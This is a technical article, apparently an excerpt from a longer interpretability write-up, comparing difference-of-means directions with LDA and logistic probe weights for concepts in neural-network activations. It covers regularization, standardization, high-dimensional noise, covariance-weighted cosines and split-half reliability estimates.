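The mean difference is the average shift in activations when the concept changes. The weights of LDA or a logistic probe describe how to combine an activation's coordinates to tell whether the concept is present, which can include cancelling variation that the coordinates share for other reasons.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) explains the distinction with a two-channel recording of brain activity. Channel 1 contains the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of the signal would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains it. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*. They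 call the direction in which the data move with the signal a *pattern*, which is $(1, 0)$ in this example.

Their second example has class averages of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$ and the within-class covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, but LDA gives the second twice as much weight, with weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. The projection onto this direction has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. The cosine between the filter and the pattern is only 0.45.

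To get from a filter $w$ back to its pattern $a$, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the data:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot x)}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output, and the denominator only sets the scale. In the example, multiplying $\Sigma$ by $(1, 2)$ gives $(0.42, 0)$, which points along the mean difference. Strictly, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of both classes together. It differs from the within-class covariance only by a term along the mean difference, and this term changes the length of the result but not its direction. Researchers who decode brain signals use the formula routinely. For instance, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to LDA decoders to find which brain areas contributed to them.

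The formula recovers the mean difference only if the filter is the LDA direction. For any other probe, it returns the pattern of that probe's output, which can include anything else the probe detects. When the examples have labels for two classes, subtracting one class mean from the other is a shorter method. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that this difference is the pattern for a two-class label. They work with concept activation vectors, the usual name for concept directions in computer vision, which researchers commonly obtain from the weights of a linear classifier.

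Pahde and colleagues also compared both kinds of vector with a known answer. They added time stamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and exchanged body parts in synthetic pictures of birds, so that they could pair images with and without the concept. The known answer was the change in activations within a pair. At all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the direction of this change than the classifier weights were, while the weights separated the two groups better. The experiment shows that the two targets are far apart in real networks. It can't show that one of them is the better description of a concept, because the difference of means estimates a change in activations by definition.

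Which direction to use depends on the purpose. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that removing a concept from activations requires the pattern, here the mean difference. Removing the component along the mean difference makes the class averages equal, so no linear probe can separate the classes better than chance on average. Removing the component along a filter leaves part of the difference. In the two-dimensional example with variances 1 and 9, removing the LDA direction leaves 62% of the length of the mean difference, and a newly fitted probe could find what remains.

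The evidence is mixed on whether the difference of means steers better and probe weights detect better, as one might expect because steering also changes activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and directions for deception, for recognizing high-stakes situations, and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They mainly measured steering by how far it shifted the model's own judgement of a transcript, where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. For high-stakes situations, in conversations unlike the training data, the strongest steering shifted the judgement by 1.34 with the difference of means and by 0.32 with an ordinary logistic probe, but the probe detected better. Deception followed the same pattern. For sycophancy, a difference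 of means detected best and a form of logistic probe steered best. They chose the layers for their performance with the difference of means, which they acknowledge as a mild bias in its favour.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studies conflicts between system and user instructions, steering with the average of four logistic directions raised compliance with the system's instruction from 13% to 53%. An LDA-type direction separated the outcomes best but raised compliance only to 16%. The steering comparison did not include a difference of means. Logistic weights can therefore steer well in some cases, but how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* reaches the same conclusion for concepts such as humour and appropriateness.

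Filters may also work less well on other texts, where the correlations they cancel may be different. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions that a model answered truthfully and tested them on hard questions that the model had learned to answer wrongly. On average, the difference of means recovered 69% of the possible improvement over the model's false answers, logistic regression 68% and LDA 60%. LDA's lower score fits this concern, but noise in the covariance estimate could also explain it.

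The mean difference also has a weakness, because it is the pattern of the label, which matches the pattern of the concept only if nothing else varies with the label. The Yoruba direction that reproduced message length is an example of this problem.

### How the ridge penalty connects the estimators

A ridge penalty changes the target as well as the noise. With ridge strength $\lambda$, the LDA target is

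$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

When $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance, $\Sigma + \lambda I$ is almost $\lambda I$, and the result is almost $\delta/\lambda$. Ridge LDA therefore moves from the LDA direction towards the difference of means as the penalty grows. In the example with variances 1 and 9, its cosine with the difference of means rises as follows.

| Ridge strength λ | Ridge LDA direction, first component set to 1 | Cosine with the mean difference |
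|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.11) | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, 0.20) | 0.83 |
| 9 | (1, 0.56) | 0.96 |
| 100 | (1, 0.93) | 0.999 |

Fel and colleagues describe the same range of directions in another way, using a statistical method called continuum regression. For a unit vector $v$, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the label and the projection of activations onto $v$, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of that projection. Continuum regression chooses the $v$ that maximizes

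$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the product depends only on the correlation, and the LDA direction maximizes it. At $\gamma = 1$, the product is proportional to the squared distance between the class averages along $v$, so the difference of means maximizes it. As $\gamma$ increases without bound, the solution approaches the direction of greatest variance, whether or not that direction is related to the concept. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for $0 \le \gamma < 1$, the solution is ridge LDA with $\lambda = \gamma V(v)/(1-\gamma)$.

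They tested these directions on pictures of land and water birds in which the background always matched the bird. They penalized a classifier during training for relying on the background direction, then measured its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With the direction at the LDA end, accuracy was 61% to 63%, depending on the classifier. Accuracy rose as the direction moved towards the difference of means, stayed roughly level for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, and then fell. The level range includes the difference of means.

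The same penalty links logistic regression to the difference of means. For the penalized loss given earlier, the weights at the minimum satisfy

$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(1-p_i)\,h_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of message $i$. A very large $\lambda$ forces $w$ towards zero, so these probabilities depend only on the intercept $b$. If the intercept is free, the best fit matches the class frequencies, which makes $p_i$ equal to $n_+/N$ for pleased messages and $n_-/N$ for annoyed ones. Substituting these values gives

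$$w \approx \frac{n_+n_-}{\lambda N^2}\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-).$$

The weights are small, but they point exactly along the difference of means. The free intercept matters when the classes differ in size. Without it, every $p_i$ is 1/2, and the weights become proportional to $n_+\bar h_+ - n_-\bar h_-$. With 600 pleased and 400 annoyed messages, this vector includes a multiple of the average activation of all messages, which can be much longer than the mean difference. Subtracting the overall average from the activations before fitting also removes this component.

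If we keep one more term in the approximation, $w$ is approximately $(\Sigma_x + 4\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$ for classes of equal size. A strongly penalized logistic probe is therefore almost the same as ridge LDA with a ridge of $4\lambda$. It gives the difference of means only when $4\lambda$ is well above the largest variance along any direction.

At the other extreme, as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the weights approach the unpenalized fit if the classes overlap. If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, lengthening a separating weight vector always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Almost all of the remaining loss then comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the weights approach the maximum-margin direction, which places the boundary as far as possible from those examples. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the same direction.

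For example, let the pleased messages be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 4)$ and the annoyed ones $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -4)$. The mean difference is $(2, 4)$, the maximum-margin direction is $(1, 0)$, and the cosine between them is 0.45. Moving the second pleased message from $(1, 4)$ to $(1, 40)$ changes the mean difference to $(2, 22)$ but leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged.

Data in this field are usually separable. Any $d + 1$ or fewer points in $d$ dimensions are separable under every labelling, except in special arrangements such as three points on one line. With 512 messages per class and 4,096 dimensions, a logistic probe with a weak penalty therefore approaches the maximum-margin direction of that sample. A logistic probe estimates the same direction as LDA only when there are enough examples for the classes to overlap.

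### Standardized activations

Researchers often standardize activations before fitting a probe, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. In standardized units, the mean difference has components $\delta_j/s_j$, and under a very strong penalty the logistic weights become proportional to them. To apply the probe to raw activations, a researcher divides each weight by $s_j$ again, which gives

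$$w_j \propto \frac{\delta_j}{s_j^2}.$$

This is not the raw mean difference. It is close to what LDA would return if it ignored all correlations between coordinates.

In the example with variances 1 and 9, the values of $s_j^2$ over both classes together are 1.25 and 9.25, because the gap between the class averages adds 0.25 to each. The strong-penalty direction then depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Cosine with the raw mean difference |
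|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.00 |
| Standardized activations, weights not converted back | 0.91 |
| Standardized activations, weights converted back | 0.80 |

Multiplying the standardized weights by $s_j$ instead of dividing would have recovered $\delta$ exactly. The two conversions differ because changing a coordinate's units scales its weight and its shift by inverse factors. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its component in the difference of means by 1,000 and divides its weight in an unpenalized logistic probe by 1,000.

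Standardizing the features and converting the weights back to raw units does not change the direction of an unpenalized probe on overlapping classes, because the fitted weights rescale to offset the change of units. It can change the direction only when the probe is penalized or the classes are separable, because the penalty and the margin both depend on lengths. Standardizing each layer separately also gives each layer its own $s_j$, so two layers with the same raw mean difference can have different strong-penalty directions.

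### Measured disagreement between estimators

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares all three estimators for detecting whether a model is about to follow the system's instruction or the user's. The LDA-type probe uses a ridge of only $10^{-6}$. The paper reports absolute cosines at the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers.

| Model | Difference of means and LDA-type probe | Difference of means and logistic regression | LDA-type probe and logistic regression |
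|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.367 |

For comparison, the average absolute cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.012. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 at its best layer, the logistic probe 0.92 and the LDA-type probe 0.97. The three probes have different boundaries, because their directions differ and a hyperplane has only one normal direction. The study instead describes the directions as distinct normals to one separating hyperplane.

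The ranking of the cosines fits the theory. LDA and logistic regression, which can share a target, agree most, and the difference of means has a lower cosine with each. At a given layer, the LDA-type direction is the difference of means multiplied by an inverse covariance. Multiplying it by that covariance would recover the difference of means almost exactly, so the cosine of 0.022 mainly reflects how unequal the estimated variances are and is weaker evidence about the concept than it seems. By the bound given earlier, a cosine this low requires the largest variance to be at least 8,000 times the smallest. Activations may vary that unevenly, but estimating the covariance matrix from too few examples also exaggerates this ratio.

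Noise may have lowered the other cosines too. The logistic probe used 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and fitted weights can vary greatly between samples of that size. The study did not measure how well any of the three estimators reproduces its own direction on fresh data, so its cosines don't separate the distance between targets from estimation noise. If errors were independent, a cosine of 0.069 could come from two perfectly measured directions whose targets have that cosine, or from targets with a cosine of 0.5 if the difference of means had a reliability of 0.95 and the probe's weights had a reliability of 0.02.

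Bajwa and Poesio compared five directions for each of their three behaviours. Two are differences of means, computed from the last token or from the average over tokens. The other three are logistic probes, which use the last token, the average, or a learned weighting of tokens. They show the cosines in a colour map but don't state them in the text, and they interpret values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions".

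That reading needs more support, since they did not measure the reliability of the directions either. Summarizing tokens differently also changes the activations, so two of these directions can have different targets even when the estimator is the same. They also fitted the ordinary logistic probes to standardized activations. In describing the cosines, they mention scaling each direction to unit length but not converting it back to raw units. If they did not convert the probe directions, part of their disagreement with the difference of means comes from the units.

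Their penalty of $\lambda = 10$ is probably weak. They used scikit-learn, which adds the penalty to the loss summed over examples. With their 2,736 training examples for sycophancy, this corresponds to a penalty of about 0.004 in the averaged loss used here. That is small compared with the average variance of standardized coordinates, which is 1, so these probes are probably far from the limit in which logistic weights follow the standardized mean difference.

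## How noise and regularization move fitted probe directions

Fitting a logistic probe or LDA involves learning from the sample how the coordinates of an activation vary together, as well as how the class means differ. Learning this covariation from few examples adds noise that the difference of means doesn't have. A ridge penalty reduces this noise but also changes the direction being estimated, so the cosine between two probes depends on the penalty through both effects.

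### More dimensions than examples

Most probes have thousands of weights and a few hundred or a few thousand training examples, so some flat boundary usually separates the classes perfectly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched for such boundaries in six text data sets at 28 layers each, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for a set of factual statements to all 28 for sarcastic headlines. The true counts may be higher, because some fits stopped before converging.

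When a boundary classifies every training example correctly, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. For example, a correctly classified example with a score of 1 contributes $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.31$ to the loss, and multiplying the weights by 10 lowers this to 0.00005. The solver returns its current weights when it stops, so the direction can depend on the stopping rule. A weak penalty restores a finite solution, but the solver can still stop before reaching it. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments with a weak preset penalty, 16 of the 20 fits at one layer reached the iteration limit.

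The training data also leave much of the direction undetermined. With 1,024 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the activations vary around their average in at most 1,023 dimensions. Adding any vector from the other 3,073 dimensions to the weights changes all training scores by the same amount, which the intercept can offset. Even perfect training accuracy therefore does not determine these components. A ridge penalty sets them to zero because they lengthen the weight vector without reducing the loss. The fitted direction then lies within the dimensions in which the sample varies, which differ from sample to sample.

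LDA fails for a related reason. The within-class covariance estimated from 1,024 examples has at least 3,074 directions with zero variance, and inverting it would require dividing by these zeros. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but is inaccurate. Suppose that all 4,096 true variances equal 1 and the sample has 5,000 examples. The estimated variances along the principal directions then range from about 0.009 to 3.6, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. The inverse multiplies the component with the smallest estimated variance by about 110 and the one with the largest by 0.28, although both should be multiplied by 1. Much of an LDA direction can therefore come from directions whose variance the sample underestimated by chance.

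### Signal and noise in a penalized logistic probe

Statisticians have worked out how large the noise is for a penalized logistic probe in an idealized setting. Let $v$ be the true direction, with length 1. Any fitted weight vector splits into a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\hat w = \alpha v + \sigma u.$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$, and $\sigma$ is the length of the noise, not a standard deviation of activations. The cosine between the fitted and the true direction is

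$$\cos(\hat w, v) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Now fit a second probe to an independent sample of the same size. If the two noise parts are perpendicular to each other, only the parts along $v$ contribute to the inner product, which is $\alpha^2$. Both vectors have squared length $\alpha^2+\sigma^2$, so

$$\cos(\hat w_1, \hat w_2) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This has the same form as the reliability $R$ of a mean difference, with $\alpha^2$ as the squared length of the signal and $\sigma^2$ as the squared length of the noise.

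*The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) shows how to calculate $\alpha$ and $\sigma$. It assumes uncorrelated Gaussian features with equal variance, and labels that follow a logistic model with one true weight vector. In the limit where the number of examples $N$ and the dimension $d$ grow at a fixed ratio $N/d$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ stop varying from sample to sample. Three equations determine them from $N/d$, the penalty $\lambda$ and the signal strength, which is how closely the labels follow the true direction. The predictions matched simulations with only 250 dimensions.

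In these calculations, a stronger penalty lowered both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, so its effect on the direction depends on which falls by the larger proportion. If $\alpha$ falls from 2 to 1 while $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the cosine with the truth rises from 0.71 to 0.89. If $\sigma$ falls only to 1, the weights are half as long but the cosine stays at 0.71.

The ratio $N/d$ also limits what any penalty can achieve in this model. The fitted weights lie in the span of the training examples, and a random $N$-dimensional subspace contains on average only a fraction $N/d$ of the squared length of a fixed direction. With 1,024 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two independent probes can therefore be at most about 0.25. Under a very strong penalty, the formula for the difference of means gives an expected cosine of only 0.14, even if the labels follow the true direction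 without error. The class averages are then only 1.6 standard deviations apart, because the boundary cuts a single cloud of points in half.

Many contrasts between prompts are far easier than this because their activations form two widely separated clusters. In Varshney's comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, the separation was 33 to 61 standard deviations. When the clusters are this far apart, the training examples cover most of the mean difference, and the limit of $N/d$ no longer applies.

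Gao and colleagues use the model to explain how a penalty works and don't expect activations to follow it exactly. They checked it by varying the number of training examples at fixed layers of two models. A predictor based on the theory tracked the resulting changes in accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.90 across 12 settings. However, they used the penalty that gave the best match in each setting, which overstates the agreement, and they tested only accuracy, which is easier to predict than direction.

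### The cost of estimating a covariance

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived a corresponding cosine for ridge LDA. They assume two Gaussian classes with the same covariance $\Sigma$, a mean difference spread randomly over the coordinates, and again a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. They compare the fitted direction $\hat w$ with the unpenalized LDA target $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the true mean difference, but they don't use the ordinary cosine. Their inner product weights the dimensions by the covariance:

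$$\cos_\Sigma(\hat w, w^*) = \frac{\hat w^\top\Sigma\, w^*}{\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma\,\hat w}\,\sqrt{w^{*\top}\Sigma\, w^*}}.$$

The covariance-weighted cosine equals the class separation along $\hat w$ divided by the largest separation along any direction, both in within-class standard deviations. In the earlier example with a mean difference of $(1,1)$ and variances of 1 and 9, the separations were 0.63 along the mean difference and 1.05 along the LDA direction. The covariance-weighted cosine between these two directions is therefore 0.60, while their ordinary cosine is 0.78. A value from this theory shows how much discriminating power a probe has lost to noise, and it can't replace an ordinary cosine between directions.

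The two measures coincide when all variances are equal. In that case, the cosine is a product of two factors. One is $\sqrt R$, the cosine between a mean difference and its true value, which is the cost of estimating the class averages. The other is the cost of estimating the covariance. When there are as many examples as dimensions and the true variances are 1, it is

$$\frac{2\,[\lambda(\lambda+4)]^{1/4}}{\sqrt\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda+4}}.$$

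| Ridge strength λ | Factor due to estimating the covariance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.996 |

With a weak penalty, the estimated covariance alone multiplies the cosine by a factor of less than one half, no matter how accurately the sample determines the class averages. This factor approaches 1 as the penalty grows, because a larger penalty reduces the influence of the estimated covariance, which isn't needed when the true variances are equal.

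Without a penalty, LDA can estimate the direction poorly even when the signal is strong. Dobriban and Wager give a formula that holds for any covariance if $N$ exceeds $d$. It implies that the covariance-weighted cosine approaches $\sqrt{1-d/N}$ as the classes move further apart. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 0.43, and raising it to 0.95 would take about 42,000 examples.

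When the variances differ, the best penalty lies between the extremes, since a very strong one returns the mean difference. The best penalty can also depend on the distance between the classes. When Dobriban and Wager calculated the limiting cosine for a covariance with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring coordinates, the penalty that maximized it increased with that distance. Two layers with the same covariance can therefore need different penalties if one separates the concept more strongly.

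### Agreement between fits is not closeness to the intended direction

A procedure that returns the same vector for every data set is perfectly reproducible, but that vector has no connection to the concept. Strong penalties cause a milder form of this problem because they make the fitted direction more reproducible while moving its target away from that of the unpenalized probe.

Let $w_\lambda$ be the target under a penalty $\lambda$, $w_0$ the target without one, and $R_\lambda$ the expected cosine between two independent penalized fits. If the sampling errors are perpendicular to both targets, the cosine between a penalized fit and the unpenalized target is about

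$$\cos(\hat w_\lambda, w_0) \approx \sqrt{R_\lambda}\,\cos(w_\lambda, w_0).$$

In the example with variances 1 and 9, a ridge of 100 gives a target direction of $(1, 0.93)$, whose cosine with the unpenalized LDA target $(1, 0.11)$ is 0.80. If the penalty raises the agreement between fits from 0.50 to 0.98, a fit's cosine with the LDA target rises only from 0.71 to 0.80. More data would bring the unpenalized fit closer to the LDA target, while a fit with the same ridge would stay at 0.80. For a researcher who wants the mean difference instead, the penalty brings the target closer to the desired direction.

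The theory of Salehi and colleagues leaves out this trade-off. When all features vary equally and independently, only the true direction is special, so the target is the same for every penalty, and stability and correctness improve together. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so stability and correctness can improve separately.

Gao and colleagues measured agreement across 18 combinations of three language models and six data sets, for a total of 768 layers. At each layer they fitted the direction 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the training pool each time, and averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of fits. They compared a logistic probe with a penalty tuned on validation data, a logistic probe with a penalty set in advance, and a difference of means. The accuracies in the table also cover three other models.

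| Estimator | Agreement between refits, median over 18 settings | Test accuracy, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 74.7% |
| Logistic probe, tuned penalty | 0.90 | 81.9% |
| Logistic probe, preset penalty | 0.81 | 78.3% |

The estimator whose directions agreed most across refits was the least accurate classifier. Tuning the penalty improved both agreement and accuracy over the preset value, with higher agreement in 15 of the 18 settings. The search included penalties up to 10,000 times the preset one, so some of the gain in agreement may come from a change in the direction being estimated rather than from less noise. Cosines between refits can't separate these two effects because they don't compare the fits with a known correct direction.

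Any two refits share about four fifths of their examples, and therefore some of their noise. As a result, the figures are higher than they would be for independent samples, and the formula $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)$ doesn't apply to them. Across the 18 settings, the average over layers ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 for the tuned probe and from 0.68 to 0.96 for the preset one.

The image experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau also favour the difference of means. They predicted that the variance falls as $1/N$ with $N$ random images, and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the measured values, where $b$ is the part that doesn't shrink over the tested range. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

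| Estimator | Variance with 10 random images | Variance with 300 random images |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic probe | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The error in the difference of means closely follows the predicted decline, while the classifier trained with hinge loss, the loss function of support vector machines, improves little after the first few dozen images. The theorem for logistic probes assumes that the dimension stays fixed as $N$ goes to infinity, and 300 images may be too few for it to apply. Randomness in the training procedure may also contribute to the remaining error.

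In a small network trained to predict income, Wenkmann and Garreau found that a stronger penalty lowered the variance of a logistic probe. They defined variance as the sum of the variances of the individual weights. A penalty lowers this sum just by shortening the weight vector, so the result shows a steadier direction only if the vectors have the same length. The random starting point of the fit made almost no difference, which suggests the variation came from the choice of examples.

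### One penalty at several depths

A fixed penalty acts more weakly on larger activations. If every activation at a layer is $s$ times as large, a probe can produce the same scores with weights that are $s$ times smaller, and the penalty on the squared weights falls by a factor of $s^2$. Fitting the larger activations with $\lambda$ thus gives the same direction as fitting the original ones with $\lambda/s^2$. Ridge LDA has the same property:

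$$(s^2\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}s\delta \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\left(\Sigma+\frac{\lambda}{s^2}I\right)^{-1}\delta.$$

This matters for comparisons between layers because every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations can grow with depth. Suppose that layer 10 has a mean difference proportional to $(1,1)$ and variances of 1 and 9, and that layer 20 has the same geometry but activations ten times as large. With ridge LDA at $\lambda = 100$, the target direction at layer 10 is $(1, 0.93)$, close to the mean difference. At layer 20 the same penalty has the effect that a penalty of 1 would have at layer 10, and the target is $(1, 0.20)$, close to the unpenalized LDA direction. The cosine between the two targets is 0.85 even with unlimited data, although the layers differ only in scale. The cosine could fall much further in real activations, because their variances differ by much larger factors.

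The difference of means avoids this problem, since doubling all activations doubles its length without changing its direction. For a probe, a researcher can divide all activations at a layer by one number, such as their average within-class standard deviation. This gives $\lambda$ the same scale at every layer and doesn't otherwise alter the direction. Standardizing each coordinate separately also removes the overall scale, but it changes the target of a penalized probe by a different amount at each layer. Neither method makes the penalty equivalent at two layers whose variances are distributed differently. If one layer has many directions of small variance and another has few, the same relative penalty suppresses a different share of the weights.

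Tuning the penalty separately at each layer solves the problem of scale, but the choice of penalty may then depend on one or two validation examples. Gao and colleagues try 100 penalties spanning a factor of a million and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the strongest of these if several tie. This is a sensible way to choose a classifier. With 200 validation texts, however, a single text changes the accuracy by half a percentage point, which can be enough to select a penalty a hundred times stronger at one layer than at the next. Easy contrasts also produce many ties. On one data set of statements about cities, the tuned probe was at least 98.8% accurate at the best layer of every model, so validation accuracy does little to determine the penalty there.

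A low cosine between two tuned probes may come from a difference in their regularization penalties. To see how much the cosine depends on the penalties, one can bring the activations from both layers to a common scale and fit probes at each layer over a range of penalties. If the cosine changes from 0.3 to 0.8 across probes that classify equally well, neither value alone describes the model.

The number of examples can change the penalty too. Some software, such as scikit-learn, adds the penalty to the summed loss, so a fixed setting is equivalent to a $\lambda$ in the averaged loss that is proportional to $1/N$. A probe fitted to half of the data then has twice the $\lambda$ of one fitted to all of it, and the two have different targets unless the researcher adjusts the setting.

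### Covariance-weighted cosines

Probes with almost perpendicular weights can still give almost the same answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements that are true by definition ranked true statements about the world above false ones in 99% of random pairs (an AUROC of 0.99, where chance is 0.5). Yet the ordinary cosine between this probe and one trained on statements about the world was near zero.

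High-dimensional noise is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two directions. Most of the data sets contained about 1,200 statements, the activations have 8,192 dimensions, and the regularization penalty was weak. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. Weights in the thousands of other dimensions have little effect on a probe's scores, so the data hardly constrain them, but an ordinary cosine counts them fully. Comparing probes fitted to separate samples of the same kind of statement would show how much of the difference is noise.

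To reduce the influence of these dimensions, they used a covariance-weighted cosine, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

It has the same form as Dobriban and Wager's cosine, except that $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations, true and false statements together. Across pairs of data sets, a linear fit on it explained 98% of the variation in the AUROC of probes trained on one data set and tested on the other ($R^2 = 0.98$). The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

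The formula largely explains this success. The expression $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores, so the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two sets of scores. If probe $B$ is the LDA direction for the test data, $\Sigma w_B$ points along the mean difference, and the weighted cosine is proportional to the correlation between probe $A$'s scores and the true labels. That correlation is closely related to the AUROC. Ying and colleagues also ran simulations in which the reference probe was an LDA direction, and found an $R^2$ of at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one. The algebra predicts a strong relation in that case. The result for Llama is more informative because it shows that the relation also holds for penalized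 logistic probes on real activations.

The weighted cosine therefore measures whether two probes rank the same texts in the same way, not whether they point in the same direction. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the perpendicular directions $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$ have a weighted cosine of 0.97, because the first coordinate dominates both sets of scores. Because the directions are perpendicular, adding one to an activation may steer a model differently from adding the other. Conversely, with the same variances, the directions $(0,1)$ and $(0.3,1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.96 but a weighted cosine of 0.32.

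A weighted comparison can still depend on the regularization. Ying and colleagues found that probes for sycophantic lies were less aligned with probes for other falsehoods in chat models than in their base models. For two pairs of Qwen models, this difference appeared with a penalty parameter of 1 but not with 0.0001.

The weighted cosine also depends on the set of texts used to compute the covariance, so the same two directions can have a different value on another set. Comparing directions from different layers also requires choosing which layer's covariance to use, because layers 10 and 20 have different covariances even for the same texts. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 at layer 10, and both have a variance of 1 at layer 20. The weighted cosine between $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$ is then 0.97 with the covariance of layer 10 and 0 with that of layer 20.

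## Measuring reliability by splitting the data

A researcher can measure how reproducible a direction is by splitting the examples in two and comparing the directions estimated from the two halves. This requires no theory of the direction's noise and works for every estimator. Converting the result into a reliability for the full sample is harder, and the algebra for that step covers only the difference of means.

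### The procedure

1. Divide the examples at random into two halves that have no example in common.
2. Run the whole estimation separately in each half, including any standardization and any tuning of a penalty.
3. Take the cosine between the two directions.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the cosines. Said and colleagues use 100 divisions.

The split-half cosine, $r$, is the average of the 100 cosines. Averaging reduces the random error from how the examples are divided, but not the error from which examples were sampled, because every division reuses the same examples. The spread of the 100 cosines is therefore not a standard error for $r$.

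The cosine in step 3 should keep its sign so that the positive and negative cosines produced by independent errors cancel in the average. If absolute values were used instead, two directions made of pure noise would have an average cosine of about 0.25 when the noise occupies about ten effective dimensions.

The reliability check should also use the same measure and the same layer as the comparison it supports. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), for example, uses the covariance-weighted cosine to compare five refits of a detector for AI-generated images. This measures how stable the detector's scores are, and the ordinary cosine between the refits could be much lower. Values from one model also may not hold for another. Henry's reference value of 0.970 is an average over seven models, and the same check gave 0.760 in gemma-2-2b.

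### From half the data to all of it

The split-half cosine describes directions estimated from half the examples, so it understates the reliability of a direction that uses all of them. For the difference of means, the correction follows from the noise formula. Let $\delta$ be the true mean difference and $V$ the expected squared length of the error in the full sample. Half the examples give twice the error variance, so

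$$r \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2V}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{V}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

Substituting this ratio into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+V/\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

In the earlier example with 512 prompts per class, 4,096 dimensions and a separation of 10, the split-half cosine was 0.758. The formula gives $1.516/1.758 = 0.862$, which matches the noise formula's value for two independent full samples. For a sample $k$ times as large as each half, the formula becomes $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$.

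Spearman and Brown derived the formula in 1910 for psychological tests, where a score is an average over test items. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* goes through the derivation, whose main assumption is that the items are parallel, meaning that a given person has the same expected score on every item, and the errors are independent and equally large. The formula carries over to the difference of means because this difference is also an average, with examples in place of items. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the difference of means falls as one over the number of random examples, and this holds exactly at every sample size.

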